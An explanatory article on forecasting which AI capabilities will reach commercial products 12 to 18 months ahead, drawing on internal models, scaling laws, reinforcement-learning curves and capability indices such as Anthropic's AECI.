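# Forecasting commercial AI models 12 to 18 months ahead from laboratories' internal models

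## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

AI laboratories train, test and use models for months before customers can buy anything comparable, and some of those models never go on sale. A forecaster can predict what customers will be able to buy in 12 to 18 months by starting from the models a laboratory already has, extrapolating to the ones it will build next, and estimating how much of their ability will reach the market and when.

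On 14 August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first publicly described an internal model it calls Model 2. The description appeared in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers its systems pose. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described two months earlier as the most capable model it had ever trained. The company had no plans to release Model 2.

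Model 2 is limited evidence about what customers will be able to buy in 2027. It shows that Anthropic could reach a certain level of ability by 15 July 2026, the last date the report covers, but not when or in what form customers will get that ability. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Its staff nevertheless used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily to write code, carry out longer tasks with software tools, and generate data, so an unreleased model may still influence the commercial ones.

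Anthropic's statement that it had "no plans to release" Model 2 did not predict a halt in its other products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 for all users on 9 November, less than three months after the disclosure, and claimed significant improvements in coding, mathematics and scientific research.

### How laboratories make and test a model

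A language model is a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers run huge quantities of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, so a probability of one quarter gives a penalty of about 1.39, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. The average penalty is the training loss, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce it.

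A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably carry out tasks. To improve this, the laboratory next trains it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes the steps in well-rewarded attempts more probable. The laboratory can pause training to save and test a version, then continue, so what outsiders think of as one model is often a series of saved versions with different abilities.

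Safety testing follows, though in practice it overlaps with training. Staff and outside specialists check whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether it behaves badly when working unsupervised. The laboratory then adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

Release often comes in steps too. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement of the first Mythos model, which Anthropic considered far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Under the draft plan, selected organisations would get early access so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic describes the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. In this field, only Fable counts as a commercial model, because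 ordinary customers can buy it.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute of the tests that AI companies had disclosed by mid-2025, lists one set of 100 "capture the flag" challenges at high-school, college and professional level. These are hacking exercises in which the solver must exploit a planted weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The score is the share solved. Some benchmarks are public, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test, while others exist only inside a company.

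### What a laboratory can see

A laboratory has two kinds of evidence about models it has not yet built. The first comes from many small models, which engineers train before committing to an expensive run to see how the loss falls as they add data and computing power. The second is the laboratory's plan for computing power, which covers which chips will arrive in which month and how many the next big run will get. Outsiders can estimate some of this plan from data-centre construction and company announcements, but they cannot see how a company divides its chips between training, research and serving customers.

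The rest of the internal evidence comes from models that already exist, at least in part. The most obvious is test scores, which a laboratory has for unfinished versions as well as finished ones, but they are harder to interpret than they look. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, highlighted Anthropic's results on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's own researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and the older Mythos Preview 54.8%. The gain for Model 2 is large, but Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, so either the test is noisy or it measures a skill that does not improve with every model. On the company's general capability index, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points.

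Anthropic said that Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for internal work, though not a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year. Mowshowitz inferred that Model 2 was probably several releases ahead for internal purposes. That reads too much into the comparison, which sets an upper limit on the improvement but no lower limit.

The tests may also stop measuring improvement. Axios quoted Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability. Once models solve nearly everything on a test, a better model gets nearly the same score. This is a problem for forecasters, who have to start from the most capable models, which these tests measure least well.

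The last source of evidence is the experience of staff who use the models every day. They notice when they can hand over a larger piece of work, or when a new version stops making a familiar mistake, and they may notice before any benchmark registers the change. But this evidence is thin. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined how Anthropic had judged the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and concluded that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers would probably have rejected that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. They accepted it because of METR's own test results after release and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. They also asked for more leading indicators, meaning evidence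 that changes before ability does, which a survey of staff impressions of a current model doesn't provide, even when the staff are well placed to judge it.

### Who else gets part of the view

System cards, in which developers report a model's test results at release, reach the widest outside audience and make some of the private evidence public. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 table, one developer's tests of automated research included two internal research suites and a survey of how staff used the model, alongside public benchmarks.

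System cards also give some indication of how a product compares with stronger models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, ranks that model no higher overall than Fable 5, then the strongest generally available model. A laboratory's newest product therefore may not be its best product or its best model. When Opus 5 went on sale, Model 2 had already existed for at least nine days without the public knowing.

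Risk reports give more information about internal models than system cards do. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 edition that system cards accompany releases, while risk reports appear every three to six months and go into more depth. It disclosed Model 2 in the August edition, in a section on the report's coverage of unreleased models. The information in that edition was already a month old at publication, so if the next edition takes six months, it will be seven months old by the time it is replaced.

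Outside evaluators can see more, on terms that the laboratories have largely set. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and it made no redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated news report from October, describes a newer arrangement that gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower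 investigations and need approval to publish.

Even METR's staff may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The same news report describes repeated disputes over information that is both commercially secret and relevant to risk. Losses from small training runs and plans for computing power seem likely to cause such disputes, since rivals could use them too. Outsiders will therefore probably have to wait longest to publish the evidence most relevant to future models.

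### The parts of the forecast

All of this evidence feeds into one relation. For a model that the laboratory does release,

C(t) = I(t − L) − S

or in words, the ability of the product at time t equals internal ability at t minus the release lag, less the product shortfall.

- C(t) is the ability of the commercial model on sale at time t.
- I is the ability of the internal model it came from. If the laboratory ships its best work, this is the internal frontier, the most capable internal model it has on a given date.
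- L, the release lag, is the time from a model's first internal use to its general sale.
- S, the product shortfall, is how much less the version on sale can do than the internal version. Safeguards that refuse certain requests contribute to it, as do cheaper versions that give up some ability.

The relation holds by definition for any single released model, because L and S are whatever lag and shortfall separate the internal version from the product. It becomes a forecast only when someone supplies values for L and S in advance, and the forecast then depends on whether past lags and shortfalls are a guide to future ones. All the terms must also be on the same scale, such as one benchmark or one index.

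A forecaster has to start from the best internal model that the company is likely to sell, which may not be its best internal model overall. On 15 July 2026 Anthropic's best internal model was Model 2, so applying the relation mechanically would have predicted that Model 2 would go on sale one lag later, contrary to the company's stated plans. OpenAI is a milder case, because it did plan to release its stronger model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, that product was a poor guide to what the company already had. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, reports that OpenAI also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and was not due for release for months.

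### Why 12 to 18 months is hard

Suppose, for illustration, that the release lag is 4 months and someone wants to know what will be on sale 15 months from now. Those products will come from models that enter internal use 15 − 4 = 11 months from now. The models a laboratory already has will account for its products over roughly the next 4 months. Later products will come from models that it has not finished training and, in many cases, has not started training.

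With the same lag, forecasting commercial models 12 to 18 months ahead requires predicting the internal frontier 8 to 14 months ahead. A longer lag would make the task easier, because more of the future products would already exist inside the laboratory. Forecasters could rely on existing internal models alone only if the lag were at least as long as the forecast horizon.

Outsiders have to forecast over a longer period because their information about the internal frontier is already old. The 11 months become 12 if the information is one month old, as it was in the August risk report on the day it appeared, and 18 if it is seven months old.

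If a forecaster overestimates the speed of internal progress by a quarter, the forecast will be nearly three months of progress too far ahead after 11 months. If the lag is two months longer than expected, customers will be two months of progress behind the forecast. Both mistakes are ordinary, and in this example they add up because both put the forecast too far ahead.

The laboratory has some evidence about the future product during those 11 months. If it plans to put an existing pretrained model through more reinforcement learning, it can already test part of that product. It also knows roughly how much computing power it will have, and it has results from its small runs. These are reasons to expect a laboratory to forecast better than an outsider, but it still cannot observe a model it has not yet trained.

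### Who needs such forecasts

A company that builds software on top of a commercial model has to decide which of the model's weaknesses to engineer around and which to leave for the next version to fix. If the next version fixes a weakness the company has worked around, months of work may be wasted. Buyers signing long contracts have a similar problem, and they also need to know the price, which the relation above leaves out. Fable 5.2 went on sale at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a forecast of its abilities made a year earlier would not have predicted either price.

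Safety teams need forecasts of internal models more than forecasts of commercial ones. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI explains that it requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached its "Critical" level of dangerous capability, or that it forecasts will reach it, whether or not it ever releases them. The lag between internal and commercial models therefore gives safety teams no extra time to prepare these safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had no model at that level. By August 2026, Axios reported, it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

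Regulators have to watch internal models as well as commercial ones. A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would not have covered Model 2, even though Anthropic's staff were using it heavily. Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models need more oversight because abilities useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons appear in them first. A regulator who accepts that argument can also use a forecast of what will be on sale in 15 months as a rough indication of what laboratories will have internally in 11 months.

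## Predicting a large model from small training runs

A laboratory forecasts a large model's loss by fitting a scaling law to the results of small training runs. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the computing power, data and number of parameters used in training. This method works well for loss but less well for predicting which tasks a model can do, which is what customers care about.

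### Fitting the curve

The simplest scaling law has one input, the computing power C that goes into training. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications:

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

L is the loss. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, since nobody can be certain which word comes next in ordinary text. The term a·C^(−b) is the part of the loss that shrinks as computing power, C, increases, where a sets the size of that part and b sets how fast it shrinks.

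To fit the formula, engineers first train models using several small amounts of computing power. Computing power is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the same amount can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Engineers try several combinations at each amount and keep the lowest loss. They then find the values of a, b and c that best match those losses and put the planned value of C into the formula.

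In this invented example, each tenfold increase in computing power leaves four fifths of the loss above the floor:

| Computing power (units of 10^20 FLOP) | Loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 (planned) | 2.41 (forecast) | 0.41 |

The three small runs give a = 1, c = 2 and b ≈ 0.097, because 10^(−0.097) is about 0.8. The planned run is four tenfold steps above the smallest one, so its forecast loss is 0.8^4 + 2, or about 2.41.

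A small error in one training run can cause a larger error in the forecast. If the third run's loss had been 2.65 instead of 2.64, the same calculation would have raised the floor by 0.20, to 2.20, and the forecast by 0.04, to 2.45. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same weakness in real models when they repeatedly fitted the law to separate samples of runs with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. Leaving out the floor doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example, it would lower the forecast to 2.32, and according to the notes to *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page of fits to real models, a formula without a floor predicts too low a loss at very large computing power.

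The small models also have to be well tuned, or they can produce a bad forecast for a good large model. Lourie and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that engineers choose before training. When they tried only 4 combinations at each model size, no scaling law appeared, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune than large ones. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

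### GPT-4 and later tests

The best-known prediction of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company reports that it fitted the three-constant formula to models trained with at most 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4, and that it predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. It made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

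OpenAI also predicted scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most 1,000 times less computing power. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem:

−average log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The formula works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from zero successes. The result therefore shows that OpenAI could predict how much an ability would improve once small models had some of it, but not when a new ability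 would appear.

For one task, Hindsight Neglect, extending the trend from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, but it rose with GPT-4.

Outsiders could not check any of this, since OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its computing power. The Marin project, which develops models in the open, has since run a stricter test by publishing its forecast in advance. Its Delphi models form a ladder, a series trained with the same recipe at increasing budgets. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a hosted copy of the models' documentation, reports that Marin used runs with 300 times less computing power to predict the final loss of the largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP, to within 0.2%. Marin later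 published a forecast loss of 2.252 for a larger model of a different design, and the run achieved a lower loss, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*.

Forecast accuracy also depends on who does the fitting. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of seven large Delphi runs. Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average. A standard formula with separate terms for parameters and data, fitted to the smaller runs of the same ladder, missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. Even the most accurate method in the comparison got worse as it extrapolated further, with its error rising from 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP to 0.032 at 10^23.

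The laboratory can compare the large run's loss with the expected curve throughout training. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma et al., 2026) shows that departures from this curve give early warning of training problems. This helps the laboratory correct its forecast, although by then the model is only months from internal use.

### From loss to test scores

Forecasters traditionally add a second curve to translate loss into something a customer would recognise. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual procedure of fitting loss against computing power and then benchmark score against loss. The score curve is often S-shaped. Models with a high loss solve almost nothing, then scores climb steeply as the loss falls and level off near the top.

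Suppose that the invented laboratory's benchmark follows

score = 100 / (1 + e^(10·(L − 2.41)))

The model would score 50% at the forecast loss of 2.41, 62% at a loss of 2.36, and 38% at 2.46. An error of 0.05 in the forecast loss, only 2% of its value, therefore moves the score by 12 points. Errors of that size are realistic, since 0.05 lies between the two average misses on the Delphi runs. The same error would matter much less on the flat part of the curve, where the score rises by about one point as the loss falls from 2.80 to 2.75.

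The laboratory would not know this curve in advance either. It would have to estimate where the steep part begins and how steep it is from its three small models, which would score about 0.3%, 2% and 9% at losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. On a benchmark of 100 questions, it could not tell 0.3% from zero.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because the steps used to calculate them weaken their correlation with the computing power used in training. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this correlation for each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of models. On one science benchmark, which they presented as typical, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the probability that a model gave to the correct answer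 among all possible continuations. The share fell to 40% when they counted only the answers on offer and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. It fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The correct answer's probability has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong answer too. This finding covers only multiple-choice questions and models of at most 13 billion parameters, so it does not explain errors on coding or other open-ended tasks.

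The relation between loss and score often fails to hold. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's.

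The 39% is the share of tasks on which a simple transformation of the loss gives a nearly straight line, not the success rate of laboratories' forecasts. A sudden S-shaped rise therefore counts as a failure even if a different formula would fit it. Some of the irregularity came from the experiments themselves. In one group's results, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The study does show that a forecaster has to check each benchmark before relying on its trend.

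Changes in training data are a more serious problem for forecasting a new generation of models. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pretraining data are the same, but this relation breaks when the data change. Even small differences in training can make loss an unreliable guide to ability. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model designs, a set of pretraining runs all finished within 1% of the lowest loss, yet the recipe with the lowest loss did not get the highest test score.

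### Replies and newer methods

One reply is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted accuracy Q directly to computing power:

−log Q = A / C^α

This is close to the formula that OpenAI used for coding problems. Across the benchmarks tested, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and the two-curve method by more than 4. The two-curve method often fit the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones less accurately, because errors in the loss forecast carried over into the predicted score.

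Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula only on models with up to 6.7 times more computing power than the ones used to fit it, compared with a factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding prediction. The error was larger on harder material, at 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The formula also held only for a given mixture of training data. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on coding and mathematics fell to roughly chance.

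Another response is to keep using the loss but measure it in more detail. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that a law combining losses on many kinds of text had low errors on 14 benchmarks, although fitting it accurately takes more than 200 separate sets of text. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed formulas with a neural network trained to extrapolate a model's record of scores and losses. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped formulas.

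These methods help little when the small models score zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the models help, such as the first 30% of a worked solution to finish. With enough help, even weak models solve some problems, and accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. They fit one formula relating accuracy to both, then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model would score unaided.

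On the Delphi ladder, the method was fitted to models of at most 10^20 FLOP and forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across all the model families tested and three benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law.

This is the best available method for dealing with missing abilities, and it spans the same factor of 1,000 as OpenAI's coding prediction. However, it has only been backtested, and van Adrichem and colleagues already had the large models' scores when they chose their formula. The method also needs either benchmarks with worked solutions or a stronger model to supply hints. Mathematics problems usually come with solutions, but a week of work on a large program has many acceptable outcomes, and nobody has yet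 shown that hints work for such tasks.

### When reinforcement learning supplies the gain

All of these laws describe pretraining. Reinforcement learning can raise scores a good deal without changing the pretrained model's loss or the computing power used in pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the highest score that models with a given pretraining budget reach after all later training. A third-party reproduction of the paper lists the finding that later models exceeded the limits estimated from earlier ones on hard mathematics and instruction following, but not on four other benchmarks.

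Reinforcement learning has its own curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on experiments and proposed an S-shaped formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate on problems held back from training, and R₀ is its value at the start.
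- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited training.
- C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs.

Here the forecaster uses the early part of a run to predict the rest of the same run, whereas pretraining laws use small models to predict a larger one. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The results followed the predicted curve closely. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000.

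Predicting the effect of doubling compute is a fairly easy test for a curve that levels off. In an invented example, a run starts at a pass rate of 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. It reaches 55% after 50,000 hours and 57.3% after 100,000. A forecaster who predicted no improvement from the doubling would miss by just over two points. Khatri and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that the ceiling is uncertain by about two points either way.

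They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one set of experiments, raising the numerical precision of the model's final layer lifted the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models and longer answers also raised it, and some methods that led early in training ended up behind. The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. The researchers left to future work laws that also cover pretraining and model size.

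*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes how useful the ceiling is, because most runs end before gains level off. It compares the S-shaped formula with a simpler one in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Both matched the data used to fit them almost perfectly, so the fit did not show whether gains would continue or stop. In mathematics, forecasts were reliable up to about twice the computing power covered by that data, but they were more erratic in coding and planning. The weaker coding forecasts are a problem for predicting commercial models, since coding is one of the main things companies sell them for.

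The pretrained model affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines this with chess, where researchers can pretrain models on human games and then reward them for correct play. Pretraining partly determined the level a model could reach through reinforcement learning, and the amount of pretraining data affected how fast it improved. A forecaster would like one formula that covers both stages, but existing scaling laws mostly treat them separately. Chess is also much narrower than the work customers give to language models.

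### What the method covers at 12 to 18 months

Given the four-month lag used earlier, commercial models 12 to 18 months away will enter internal use in 8 to 14 months. A laboratory will already have designed some of them. If it has settled the data, the model design and the computing power, and has trained a matching series of small models of increasing size, it can forecast the pretraining loss before the run begins. The Delphi results suggest that a careful team could forecast this loss to within a few hundredths. The laboratory can also forecast scores on tests that its small models partly pass, with an error of several points or more.

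The forecast depends on the computing power arriving as planned. If the invented laboratory gets only half of its 10,000 units, the forecast loss rises from 2.41 to 2.44, and the score on its benchmark falls from 50% to 43%.

Forecasts of reinforcement learning start later because they use data from the first part of the run. For a model due in 11 months, that run may not have begun. The laboratory can use the curve from its previous model instead, but then it has to assume that the curve's ceiling will stay the same or guess how far a better pretrained model will raise it.

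The method doesn't account for later changes to the training recipe. If researchers find better data or a better way to train in month five, the laboratory will adopt it, and the old curve will no longer describe the model being built. Laboratories mostly adopt changes that help, so a forecast based on today's recipe will tend to be too low. Laboratories can correct the forecast by training a new ladder after each major change. Outsiders see neither the ladder nor the change, so they have to work from the scores of finished models.

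## Extending a capability index built on internal tests

Finished models come with benchmark scores, but few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, so a forecaster can plot the best score against time and extend the line.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, publishes a capability index called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own version, which relies largely on tests that outsiders cannot run and includes models they cannot use, so it should show a change in the company's progress before any public index does. It did so in April 2026, but the change was a poor guide to the company's next two products.

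### Putting every model on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind both indices. They give each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, on the same scale, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, which is also its chance of success on a typical task.
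- C_m is the capability of the model (not computing power, as in the scaling laws).
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the steepness, or how quickly scores climb as capability rises. It is high when the tasks are all about equally hard and low when they range from easy to hard.
- σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

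The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In this invented example, three models have results on two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

Models A and C have no test in common, but Model B has results on both and links them. To find the capabilities, set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, assume that both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, and turn the formula round:

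C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

Model A's score of 50% puts its capability at 0. Model B's 88% puts its capability at ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. Model B scores 12% on the hard benchmark, which places its capability about 2 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also about 4, twice as far above Model A as Model B is.

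This answer depends on the assumed steepness. If the hard benchmark had a steepness of 2, Model B would be only 1 unit below its difficulty, and Model C's estimated capability would be 3 instead of 4. Testing Model C on the easy benchmark might not settle which estimate is right, because a model with a capability of 3 would score 95% and one with a capability of 4 would score 98%, and a few questions with wrong answer keys could account for that difference. An index therefore needs benchmarks that are still hard for its best models.

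The scale is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does halving them all and doubling every steepness. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The ECI's public scale is different and appears to be fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In Epoch AI's table, both models have exactly these scores, and they are the only record-setting models without an error range.

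Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to link the benchmarks together. They then estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness by finding the values that most closely reproduced the scores.

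The capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation used no dates. The slope was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 ECI points. Over 15 months, the slope implies a gain of 0.69 units, with a range of 0.56 to 0.84. This range reflects uncertainty about the past slope but doesn't allow for a change in it. Ho and colleagues called their own extrapolation naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

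A single score also doesn't show how models differ in particular skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one, which Ho and colleagues took as weak evidence that developers concentrate on different skills. A company can therefore raise its score by improving the skills the benchmarks cover, which is especially worrying when the company chooses the benchmarks.

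### Anthropic's version and the jump of April 2026

Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI) in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026. The calculation covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones. That is more than the single Model B in the example, but Anthropic considers it too few to compare AECI scores directly with public ones.

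To check whether progress is accelerating, Anthropic takes each Claude model's best score across its settings and keeps only the models that set a new company record. It picks one of the earlier models as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

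Anthropic compared the index's growth rate before and after three breakpoints, set at the three models before Mythos Preview, and found that the later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

The ratios differ because the later line rests on very few models. Opus 4.6 went on sale two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so using the last breakpoint means annualizing a single two-month jump. Over 15 months, the older rate of 15.5 points a year would add about 19 points, while the two newer rates would add 36 and 84. The fit doesn't rule out the last figure, though few forecasters would believe it.

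A forecaster should also date every model the same way, by first internal use to measure the internal trend or by sale date to measure the commercial one. Mixing the two can create or hide a jump, because a difference in release lag then looks like a difference in the speed of progress. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its announcement and 19 days after Opus 4.6 went on sale.

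Anthropic recalculated the slope ratio after leaving out whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found it relatively stable. It also repeated the calculation for each past release date using only the data available then. This walk-forward test guards against mistaking a shortage of hard benchmarks for a break in the trend. The newest model always has the fewest hard benchmarks to measure it, so every new model might look like a break at first and then return to the trend once harder tests arrive. Anthropic explained the purpose of the test but gave no figures for its outcome alongside the slope ratios.

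The error ranges come from repeating the calculation 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the score depends on which existing benchmarks are included, but not how adding harder ones that nobody has written yet would change it. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's score more uncertain than those of earlier models.

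Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up in the period leading to Mythos Preview, and attributed the speedup to human research rather than to help from AI. It said it did not know whether the speedup would continue with future models.

### The next products stayed on the old line

The first new evidence came nine days later, when Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4.7. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic published a chart in which the new model beat Opus 4.6 and competing models on several benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview.

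In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a single line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year, slightly below the early slopes in the two-piece fits. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above this line, which is within the normal error and equivalent to less than a month of progress at that slope. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

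thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its greater size, which would explain why a new Opus model did not share it. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and also landed on the old line. For both products, extending the old trend gave a good forecast. A forecaster who had assumed that the internal jump would carry over to the next product would have put Opus 4.7 nearly five points too high.

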